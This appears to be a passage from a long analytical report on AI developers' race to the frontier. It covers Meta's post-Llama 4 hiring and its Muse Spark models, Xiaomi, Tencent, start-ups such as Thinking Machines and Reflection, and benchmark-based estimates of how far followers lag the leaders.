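Meta had also lost many of the people who built its first models. TBPN Digest's *Meta delays Llama 4 Behemoth as 11 of 14 researchers leave* (2025) reports that eleven of fourteen Llama researchers had left. These fourteen are probably the people who wrote the first LLaMA paper, some of whom had left for Mistral. But Mistral's founders left before Meta trained Llama 3, which succeeded, so the departures only partly explain Llama 4's failure.

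### Meta's new team

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its AI work, and the best people from his evaluation team came with him. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta had also hired at least 14 researchers by the end of that month, mostly from OpenAI, with a few from Anthropic and Google. A typical offer was $200 million over four years, according to Patel and colleagues.

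Meta's later hires included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines. In April 2026 Meta recruited three people from OpenAI's computing team. Kan and colleagues say one of them had quit by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure group. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) describes that group as bloated, with middle managers spending resources on over-engineered technology, problems that new researchers could not easily fix.

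The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company had rebuilt its AI software from the ground up in nine months and had deliberately kept this model small. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark came fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks with tools. Kan and colleagues note that it trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks, and by that measure Meta had lost ground since Llama 3.

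It then improved quickly. The table counts months from June 2025. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis corrected one test and changed how it graded three others, which raised the score of the unchanged Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points, so scores are comparable only within a column. The earlier scores come from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), and the later ones from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

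| Model | Released | Months after first hires | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 10 | 43 | Not given |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 13 | 51 | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 14 | 54 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 15 | Not released | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison | | | 59 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 5, for comparison | | | 61 | 63 |
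| Claude Fable 5.1, for comparison | | | Not released | 66 |

In July, Muse Spark 1.1 matched GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of three models that OpenAI released that week. Meta therefore had a competitive model about 13 months after the first hires. Two months later, Meta matched GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, and a version in limited preview scored 62. Meta dates the overhaul to July or August 2025, and counting from then would shorten these times by a month or two.

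Artificial Analysis announced that Meta had reached the frontier, but in August a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading labs in both its models and its development work.

Later results support the employee. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3 a 37 on a harder version of its index, below the median of 44 for comparable models. For version 5, introduced on 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis took 60% of the index from tests with private questions or held-out answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models. The best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. Developers that are catching up generally seem to do better on public tests, which they can prepare for.

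Meta's own research suggests the same. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compared the company's October model, Muse Wonder Full, with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that resembled those used in post-training and on tasks that did not. When the two models were equally good at the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full was better at the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger pretrained model. If that is right, some of Muse Spark's rapid progress came from practice on particular kinds of work, and Meta had to go back to pretraining to broaden the gains.

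### What else changed at Meta

The hires were one part of the overhaul. In May 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to work full-time writing tasks for reinforcement learning. It had also begun recording its employees' screens and keystrokes, because records of real office work help make such tasks realistic. By comparison, Kan and colleagues calculate that experts working through Mercor, a large supplier of training data, did the work of about 4,800 full-time employees that spring.

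Muse Spark 1.3 improved on version 1.2 mostly in the kind of work these tasks train. On a test of banking customer service, for example, its score rose from 35% to 47%. The new tasks could account for much of the gain, but Meta has not published an ablation to show how much.

Meta also gained computing power. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a group of data centres in Ohio that draws about a gigawatt. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have about as much training compute as OpenAI and Anthropic through 2027. More chips can't fully explain Meta's recovery, since it already had plenty when Llama 4 failed. But the new researchers arrived with new managers, new software and new data, so outsiders can't tell what each contributed.

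### Xiaomi and Luo Fuli

The phone maker Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli, who had helped build the kind of model it wanted. Tech Buzz China's *Luo Fuli* (2026) traces her career from Alibaba to High-Flyer and DeepSeek in 2022, where she became a core developer of DeepSeek-V2. On 12 November 2025, she announced that she was head of Xiaomi's MiMo team, according to Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025).

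| Model | Released | Months after Luo's announcement | Parameters | Compared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo | April 2025 | 7 months before | 7 billion | A small reasoning model |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 1 | 309 billion (15 billion active) | Close to DeepSeek V3.2 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | March 2026 | 4 | 1 trillion | Near GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, by Xiaomi's account |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | April 2026 | 5 | 1.02 trillion (42 billion active) | 53.8 on the index; DeepSeek V4-Pro 51.5 |
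| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | 10 | Not given | 46.3 on a later version; GLM-5.3 45 |

DIGITIMES made the comparison for V2-Flash, and Ben's Bites' *Xiaomi unveils its MiMo-V2 AI models* relays the claim about V2-Pro. The V2.5-Pro scores come from MEO Advisors' copy of the index, dated June 2026. SiliconANGLE reported the V2.6-Pro scores, which Xiaomi itself cited. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 a month later, the top models with released weights were from DeepSeek and Zhipu.

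Xiaomi went from a small model to the top group of open-weight developers within half a year of Luo's announcement, but this is weaker evidence for learning by hiring than it seems. V2-Flash came out only five weeks after the announcement, which is too short a time to design and train a 309-billion-parameter model. Either the existing team had done most of the work or Luo had been involved much earlier. The second is quite possible, since Zhang (2025) notes media reports from late 2024 that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had recruited her for tens of millions of yuan a year. If she started then, she may also have influenced the first MiMo, so it isn't a clear baseline for what Xiaomi could do without her.

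The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V2.5 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* says the company trained V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens using 8-bit numbers, and that the model can predict several tokens at once. DeepSeek had described both techniques in its V3 report, so their use doesn't show whether Xiaomi learned them from Luo or from the paper. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 70% of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. That is impressive for a company whose first language model was a year old.

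Mistral offers a partial comparison. It adopted DeepSeek's V3 design without a prominent DeepSeek veteran, and did much less well. But it was also short of chips, whereas KrASIA's *Former DeepSeek researcher joins Xiaomi* (2025) mentions reports of a planned 10,000-chip cluster at Xiaomi. Luo's experience may have saved Xiaomi a good deal of time, but two other Chinese developers she did not work for, Alibaba and MiniMax, had models that scored higher than V2.5-Pro in the June ranking.

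### Tencent and Yao Shunyu

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, had been training its own Hunyuan models since 2023 but had fallen behind other Chinese developers. On 17 December 2025 it made Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist and head of two new departments, one for AI infrastructure and one for language models, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026).

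Yao was a less obvious source of training know-how than Luo. He had joined OpenAI only in August 2024, after a doctorate at Princeton, and Tech Buzz China (2026) lists him as a core contributor to two OpenAI agents, Operator and Deep Research. This work gave him recent experience of how a leading laboratory gets models to use tools, but not necessarily of how it pretrains them.

Tencent released Hy3 preview in late April 2026, four months after his appointment. It has 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. Tencent (2026) says it had rebuilt its pretraining and reinforcement learning software since February. OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm* reports that Tencent itself judged the model its best yet and level with the top Chinese models, but behind those of OpenAI and Google. Four months is so short that the engineers already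 at Tencent must have done much of the work.

In a June 2026 conversation, machine-translated in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026), Yao described what he had changed and said there were no secrets. He said that a team has to get its infrastructure and data right, and that the algorithms are relatively simple. He added that hiring, release timing and daily trade-offs have no formula and depend on taste.

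For example, Yao said that before Tencent's pretraining was ready, he sent his strongest post-training engineers to help improve the company's chatbot, Yuanbao. Many of them didn't see why. He thought later models would benefit more from keeping the chatbot's users and winning the trust of the people who ran it, because the team would need their data and feedback. A competitor could copy this decision once it knew about it, but a paper on Hy3 would be unlikely to mention it. If Yao brought something from OpenAI that Tencent could not have learned by reading, it was probably this kind of judgement, though he may equally have developed it at Tencent.

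### What studies of hiring predict

Economists have studied similar moves in other industries, often through patents, because a patent cites the earlier ones it builds on. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to firms in other countries. The hiring firm picked up more knowledge from the engineer's old employer when it was less tied to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what it already knew, and when the engineer worked outside its core fields. *Markets for Inventors* (Palomeras and Melero, 2010) concludes from this work that hiring is especially useful for exploring unfamiliar technology.

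Xiaomi fits these conditions best. It had little history in large language models and hired someone from one of the most inventive laboratories in the field. Meta fits them only partly. It knew a great deal about pretraining, so, going by the study, veterans would be expected to add less there. But Patel and colleagues thought Meta was very far behind in reinforcement learning and in testing its own models, where recruits from OpenAI and Scale had more to teach it. Throwing out its old software also made Meta less dependent on its past, but left it without a new model for nearly a year.

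*The effect of Learning by Hiring on Productivity* (2012), which uses Danish employment records from 1995 to 2005, finds that recruiting technicians and highly educated workers from other firms raised the hiring firm's value added by only about 1% to 2% on average. An average over ordinary firms is a poor guide to what happens when a few dozen researchers take charge of some of the world's largest clusters, but it is a reason to doubt that the new hires alone produced changes as large as Meta's or Xiaomi's.

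Other developers were improving at the same time. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of laboratories with a model above 50 points rose from two in early June 2026 to six by mid-July. Meta was one of them with 51, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, and Moonshot had not hired a team from OpenAI. Any well-funded developer could therefore probably have made some of Meta's progress that year. Llama 4 is the main reason to think that hiring still mattered, because Meta fell behind in early 2025 despite having the money, the chips and the same published papers as everyone else.

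## Developers with famous founders or large budgets that have not reached the frontier

Meta recovered after hiring people from OpenAI, but several start-ups that began with former OpenAI staff are still well short of the frontier. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple are also well short of it, although they could afford almost any cluster they wanted. Looking only at Anthropic and xAI would therefore overstate how reliably experienced staff and money lead to success.

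| Developer | Experienced people | Money or chips | First large model of this effort | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI, from March 2022 | A co-founder and several researchers of DeepMind | About $1.5 billion raised | June 2023, after 15 months | A personal chatbot |
| Thinking Machines Lab, from February 2025 | OpenAI's former technology chief and senior researchers | Over $2 billion raised | July 2026, after 17 months | Models that customers can adapt |
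| Reflection AI, from March 2024 | Two DeepMind researchers, later others | About $4.6 billion raised | October 2026, after 31 months | The best open-weight model |
| Safe Superintelligence, from June 2024 | OpenAI's former chief scientist | About $8 billion raised | None | Superintelligence, with no product before it |
| Microsoft | Most of Inflection's staff, from March 2024 | About 15,000 H100s for one model | August 2025 | Its own models alongside OpenAI's |
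| Amazon | The founders of the start-up Adept, from June 2024 | Its own chips and data centres | December 2024 | Cheap models for cloud customers |
| Apple | Former Google researchers | 8,192 Google chips for one model | June 2024 | Features for its own devices |

### Inflection's staff, before and after Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection with the DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Their chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a friendly companion. In Inflection's own tests, its first model beat GPT-3.5. Inflection-2.5, announced in March 2024, achieved over 94% of GPT-4's average score with 40% of the training compute, by the company's figures.

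Inflection released Inflection-2.5 two years after the company's founding. GPT-4 was a year old and Anthropic had just released Claude 3 Opus, so Inflection was still behind, but it had come close to the frontier faster than Anthropic did. Twelve days later, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues left for Microsoft, which reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users and earned very little, while each new model would have cost more than the last. Inflection gave up for business reasons, and nothing suggests that its researchers had reached the limit of what they could train.

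Suleyman's team was slower at Microsoft than at its previous company, even though Microsoft was much richer. The team's first large model there, MAI-1-preview, came out 17 months after they arrived and entered LMArena's ranking in 13th place. But Suleyman later said that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred the company from training models above a certain size. A new agreement removed that restriction in October 2025.

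Microsoft launched seven models of its own the following June, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model. According to jdinkla, a personal blog, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on AIME 2025 and 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, which put it near Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. These are second-hand figures for two public tests, but if they are right, Microsoft improved a great deal in the seven months after it became free to try.

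### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, founded Thinking Machines with some of the most experienced people in the field. John Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and led much of the reinforcement learning behind ChatGPT, and Barret Zoph had run post-training at OpenAI. The other co-founders included Lilian Weng, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch. Three of these six left before the company released a large model. Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

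Thinking Machines' early products were not attempts to build frontier models. Tinker, from October 2025, lets customers adapt open-weight models. In May 2026 the company previewed what it calls interaction models, which SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions* (2026) describes as a way to avoid pauses in conversations with AI.

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first general model for broad use, on 15 July. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026), it scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, three points above the previous best American open-weight model. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* ranks it thirteenth of roughly a hundred models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on the same index.

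Thinking Machines said in its announcement that Inkling was not the strongest model available, according to The Decoder. Its selling point was its open weights, which let companies train the model further on their own data and run it on machines they control, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) explains. A model for that purpose has to be a good starting point for further training, but it doesn't have to outperform Claude.

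The aim may not explain the whole gap, though. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and Thinking Machines pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Yet Inkling trailed the best Chinese open-weight models, among which Artificial Analysis includes V4-Pro. One possible reason is that Inkling was Thinking Machines' first large model, while DeepSeek had already trained several generations of them. Another is that Inkling's training tokens included images, audio and video, which probably did little for its score on a mainly text-based index.

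The design at least suggests a capable team. Raschka noticed unusual features, including short convolutions (which blend each token with its near neighbours) in every block and a learned representation of the distance between tokens instead of the usual fixed formula. Any departure from a published design can destabilise a large training run, and a company that only wanted a respectable first model could have copied DeepSeek's design, as Mistral did.

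Two weeks later, the company released a much smaller model, Inkling Small. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports that it scored 40 with less than a third of Inkling's parameters. In *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, the commentator mtslive had already taken early results for the small model as a sign that the company would improve faster than the frontier.

### Reflection's late start on large models

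Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind to found Reflection AI in early 2024. Antonoglou had helped build the Go program AlphaGo. According to a profile accompanying Chowdhery's talk *RL for Autonomous Coding*, they worked on coding agents for about the first year, and their agent Asimov initially ran on other companies' models. The company did not present itself as a developer of large open models until October 2025, when it had $2 billion in new funding. It said then that it had already built a system able to train very large mixture-of-experts models "at frontier scale".

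Antonoglou hoped the company's first release would be "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" and planned to release it later in 2026 (Heath, 2026, *Inside Reflection*). The company had already missed its original target of early 2026, according to FutureSearch.

Reflection released Beam 1.0 on 16 October 2026 with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Reflection considered it competitive with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on coding and agentic tasks, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. It scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's broader index, when a model needed 54 to place fifth overall. FutureSearch ranks it tenth among open-weight models, sixteen points behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

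Reflection now emphasises cost. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the company is betting customers will accept a slightly weaker model if it uses far fewer tokens per task. He adds that neither Beam nor the larger open model Meta had released the day before matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working at a command line. Beam did not meet the standard Antonoglou himself had set.

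Beam was also a hurried first attempt. Reflection's cluster at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site, which it rents for about $150 million a month, came online only in June. FutureSearch reports that Reflection called Beam a quick preview and trained it in under four weeks with fairly modest compute. The company grew from about 60 employees in the autumn of 2025 to about 230 a year later, so many of them had only recently joined. A larger model was reportedly due in early 2027. Measuring from the company's founding, 31 months earlier, makes Reflection look much slower at training than it was.

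Reflection may not get to release that model under its own name. Business Standard's *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NVIDIA might hire Reflection's staff and license its technology, the same kind of deal in which Inflection lost most of its staff.

The scores below are comparable only within a column, because version 5 of the index is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a newer version of Moonshot's large model.

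| Model | Mid-October 2026 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | About 25 | 12 |
| Inkling Small | Not given | 10 |
| Beam 1.0 | 30 | 17.7 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Not given | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Not given | 30.6 |
| Best open-weight model | 46 (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 46.5 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

By November 2026 Thinking Machines had tripled the score of its small model in about four months, and even the new Mini easily beat the original flagship. Some of the gain could have come from other developers' models, since the company had used Kimi K2.5's output for Inkling. Its models still scored far below Claude Opus 5.5's 58, but such fast improvement suggests that Inkling's weak score understated what the team could do.

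### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence to build superintelligence without releasing products along the way. It has published no model, paper or benchmark score that outsiders could use to judge its progress. One of its three founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

The start-up has raised about $8 billion by FutureSearch's count, including $5 billion from NVIDIA in July 2026. The two companies say the access to new chips that comes with NVIDIA's investment will increase the start-up's compute about tenfold. The start-up has only about 50 employees, and from public records FutureSearch could confirm just two who had been senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some of the others may be excellent researchers with short public records.

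NVIDIA may have seen encouraging results in private, so the developer's silence is not evidence of failure. NVIDIA's investment is only weak evidence of success, because it will help the developer buy chips that NVIDIA sells.

### Amazon and Apple

Amazon has not yet had a model among the leaders. It announced its Nova models in December 2024, six months after hiring the founders and much of the staff of Adept, whose chief executive had been a vice-president at OpenAI. Nova Pro scored 85.9% on MMLU in Amazon's tests, against 88.7% for GPT-4o, which was almost seven months old. Amazon called the models frontier-class but stressed that they cost at least 75% less than the best comparable models on its cloud service. A second generation followed in December 2025, the same month Amazon put Peter DeSantis, a senior engineer from its cloud business, in charge of both its models and its chips.

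Amazon's experience doesn't clearly show that compute isn't enough to reach the frontier, even though few companies own more of it. Amazon has never said how much compute it used to train Nova, and its most famous cluster, with nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips, was for Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers, so it could profit from a frontier model without training one.

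Apple had the money for a large cluster but didn't spend it on one. It trained the server model it presented in June 2024 on 8,192 of Google's older TPU v4 chips, which together have about the same peak speed as 2,300 H100s. Around the same time, Meta was using about 16,000 H100s for Llama 3. Apple postponed an improved version of Siri in March 2025, and that July Ruoming Pang, who led its foundation-model team, left for Meta.

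In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple said it had evaluated the options and found Google's technology the most capable. The decision implied that Apple's own models were not good enough, though Apple sells phones and can pay a supplier for models.

### Weak tests of veterans and compute

These start-ups show that a team of veterans will not necessarily reach the frontier soon after it starts. Thinking Machines had as much relevant experience as xAI's founders but took more than twice as long to release its first large model. Beam was far from the best open-weight model. But neither company yet had the compute that xAI used for Grok 3. Thinking Machines' largest order, at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA systems, will not start to arrive until early 2027. Anthropic also had no public product seventeen months after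 its founding.

Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are an even weaker test of whether compute is enough to reach the frontier. A contract held Microsoft back, Apple used a small cluster, and Amazon built its most famous cluster for another developer. Llama 4 is much better evidence that a cluster can't replace a good training recipe. A rich company acquires training know-how only if it keeps doing large runs of its own. The three companies could postpone those runs because each had a partner with better models (OpenAI for Microsoft, Anthropic for Amazon and Google for Apple). Meta and xAI had no such partner, and both rebuilt their teams when their models fell behind.

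### When the newcomers might arrive

FutureSearch has forecast when six well-funded start-ups will first have a frontier model. As with xAI, a top-five model counts as frontier, and so does an unreleased one that experts rank with the leaders' best. Each interval runs from the date by which FutureSearch estimates a 10% chance that the company will have a frontier model to the date by which it estimates a 90% chance. The last column gives FutureSearch's central forecast of each company's compute, measured by electrical power.

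| Laboratory | Best-known founder | Central date | Interval | Compute, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 GW |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 GW |
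| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 GW |

The last three dates are weak evidence about skill, because all three developers could succeed on their own terms without ever appearing on a language-model index. Silver, who led AlphaGo, wants systems to learn from their own experience instead of human text. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't think language models lead to human-level intelligence. Dean and three other prominent Google researchers founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 to automate research, and FutureSearch expects it to use other developers' models for much of that work.

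For the first three developers, the central forecast dates fall nearly seven years or more after founding, whereas xAI met the same standard after 28 months and Moonshot after 40. FutureSearch has reasons to expect slower progress now, because OpenAI is working towards ten gigawatts of computing capacity and one leader can occupy several of the top five places. The forecast therefore depends partly on how many of those places the leaders will hold. When version 5 of the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI held all five and Google held none.

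These are one forecaster's judgements, and he calls the question hard. He also expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the newcomers has a serious model, a view that many researchers don't share. He had forecast that Reflection would release its flagship model in January 2027, with a range from mid-October 2026 to October 2027. That model, Beam, came out at the very start of the range. He gave Thinking Machines a late date largely because of Inkling's score, but Inkling 2 has weakened that reason.

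The American start-up Magic disputes that only very large companies can do this work. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that Magic's training recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as the recipes behind the leading open-weight models. Magic says it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4-Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, for about $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a run ten times as large, which it says beat every open pretrained model.

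Magic's figures are consistent, since a fiftieth of V4-Pro's compute is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the half of GPT-3's total that Magic mentions. But Magic ran the test itself and measured perplexity, which is how well a model predicts a sample of text. Training on text that resembles the sample can lower perplexity without making the model more useful. Even a real fiftyfold gain would not put Magic ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic, because their unpublished training methods may be just as efficient and they have far more chips. An independent test of Magic's model on practical tasks, after ordinary post-training, would show how much of the gain is real.

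## The cases side by side, with compute taken into account

Of the twelve developers in the table, only Anthropic and xAI have released a model that clearly equalled or beat the best one available at the time. The months are counted from each developer's founding, except for Meta and Xiaomi, where they are counted from the first prominent hires. "Competitive" means that a model matched one that a leading developer was still selling.

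| Developer and start | Veterans of other laboratories at the start | Months to first competitive model | Months to the frontier | Training compute of a main model (FLOP) | Use of rivals' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2019 | None known | Unclear | Not reached | GLM-5: 7 × 10²⁴ | Unknown |
| Anthropic, January 2021 | About 25 from OpenAI | 26 | 38 | Claude 3 Opus: 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Unlikely at the start |
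| Inflection AI, March 2022 | Several from DeepMind | 15 | Not reached | Inflection-2.5: 8 × 10²⁴ | Unknown |
| xAI, March 2023 | Most of the founders | 8 | 23 | Grok 3: 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Some by accident, it says |
| Moonshot AI, March 2023 | Founder had worked with Google researchers | 28 or fewer | Not reached (top five after 40) | Kimi K2: 3 × 10²⁴; K3 unknown | Alleged by two rivals and the US government |
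| Mistral AI, April 2023 | Three founders from DeepMind and Meta | 7 | Not reached | Unknown | Denied for Magistral |
| DeepSeek, May 2023 | Almost none | 12 | Not reached | V3: 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Alleged by Anthropic |
| Reflection AI, March 2024 | Two founders from DeepMind | Unclear | Not reached | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | OpenAI's former chief scientist | Nothing released | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
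| Thinking Machines, February 2025 | Senior people from OpenAI | Unclear | Not reached | Inkling: 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes, Kimi K2.5's |
| Meta's new team, June 2025 | At least 14, mostly from OpenAI | 13 | Not reached | Unknown | Unknown |
| Xiaomi, November 2025 | One from DeepSeek | 4, by its own account | Not reached | MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 7 × 10²⁴ | Unknown |

The 12 months given for DeepSeek refer to V2, which in May 2024 came within half a point of the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in data that Epoch AI compiled to measure how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI inferred the compute figure for Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores, so it is not evidence of how efficiently Anthropic used its chips. The compute figure for Inflection-2.5 is 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

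### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and found the last date on which the leading American model had scored no higher, treating differences of up to one point as ties. The gap was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

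Open-weight models seem closer. Epoch AI puts their average lag at four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. But nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so much of the difference between four months and seven must come from the method and the period. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI refitted its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can still count as level. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points suggests a lag of nearly seven months, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

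Government testers have also estimated the gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek had estimated three to six. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two with questions that developers could not have seen. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that V4-Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was closer to GPT-5 in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. CAISI concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder suspects the agency of a political agenda and notes that Artificial Analysis's index showed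 a roughly constant gap.

Epoch AI's index can also be used to calculate each developer's lag. Its frontier has risen almost in a straight line since April 2024, by about 1.25 points a month, so a model 5 points below the line is four months behind. The table shows the smallest and largest lags up to February 2026. A negative lag means a model was above the line.

| Developer | Smallest lag, months | Largest lag, months |
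|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral AI | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

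The largest lags depend heavily on release dates, because a developer's lag grows by a month for every month it releases nothing. Meta had released no major model for ten months when its lag reached 19.5 months. Muse Spark, which Meta released two months later, scored about as high as models two to four months older. xAI's lag of 11.5 months is partly due to Epoch AI's data dating Grok 3 to April 2025, although xAI released it in February.

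The smallest lags are better evidence of what a team can do, but they depend on the choice of tests. Anthropic was never on the line, even though Claude 3 Opus had led Chatbot Arena. Cloutier and colleagues point out that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and didn't compete for the top scores on the 2025 reasoning benchmarks.

Cloutier and colleagues also think followers are getting faster. They divide the history of language models into three periods and score the main models of each on benchmarks typical of the time. Open-weight models took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 to match o1 and 4.8 to match Claude Opus 4.5, so the time roughly halved with each period.

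Three points are weak evidence of a trend, and this trend depends on which models are counted. On Epoch AI's index, Mistral's Mixtral was about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo in December 2023, which would shorten the first interval to nine months. In the third period, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With these choices, the intervals become 9, 8.5 and 6 months, still declining, but much more slowly.

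### Why the true distance may be larger

Public benchmarks make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. In 2026 open-weight models were about four to six months behind on a group of public tests and eight to ten months behind on a group of private ones. Some of that difference may not be real, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. But less familiar tests also tend to show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

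Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the American frontier depend on the index used. At its release in July 2026, it was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the gap at about 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, based on preliminary results. Agentic tasks and short programming problems, at which K3 was strong, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. In research-level mathematics, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

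K3 also did much worse than the leading American models at attacking computer systems, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model that has learned from a rival's answers would be weak in areas where few of those answers were available. However, CAISI based its estimate of K3's cyber ability on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

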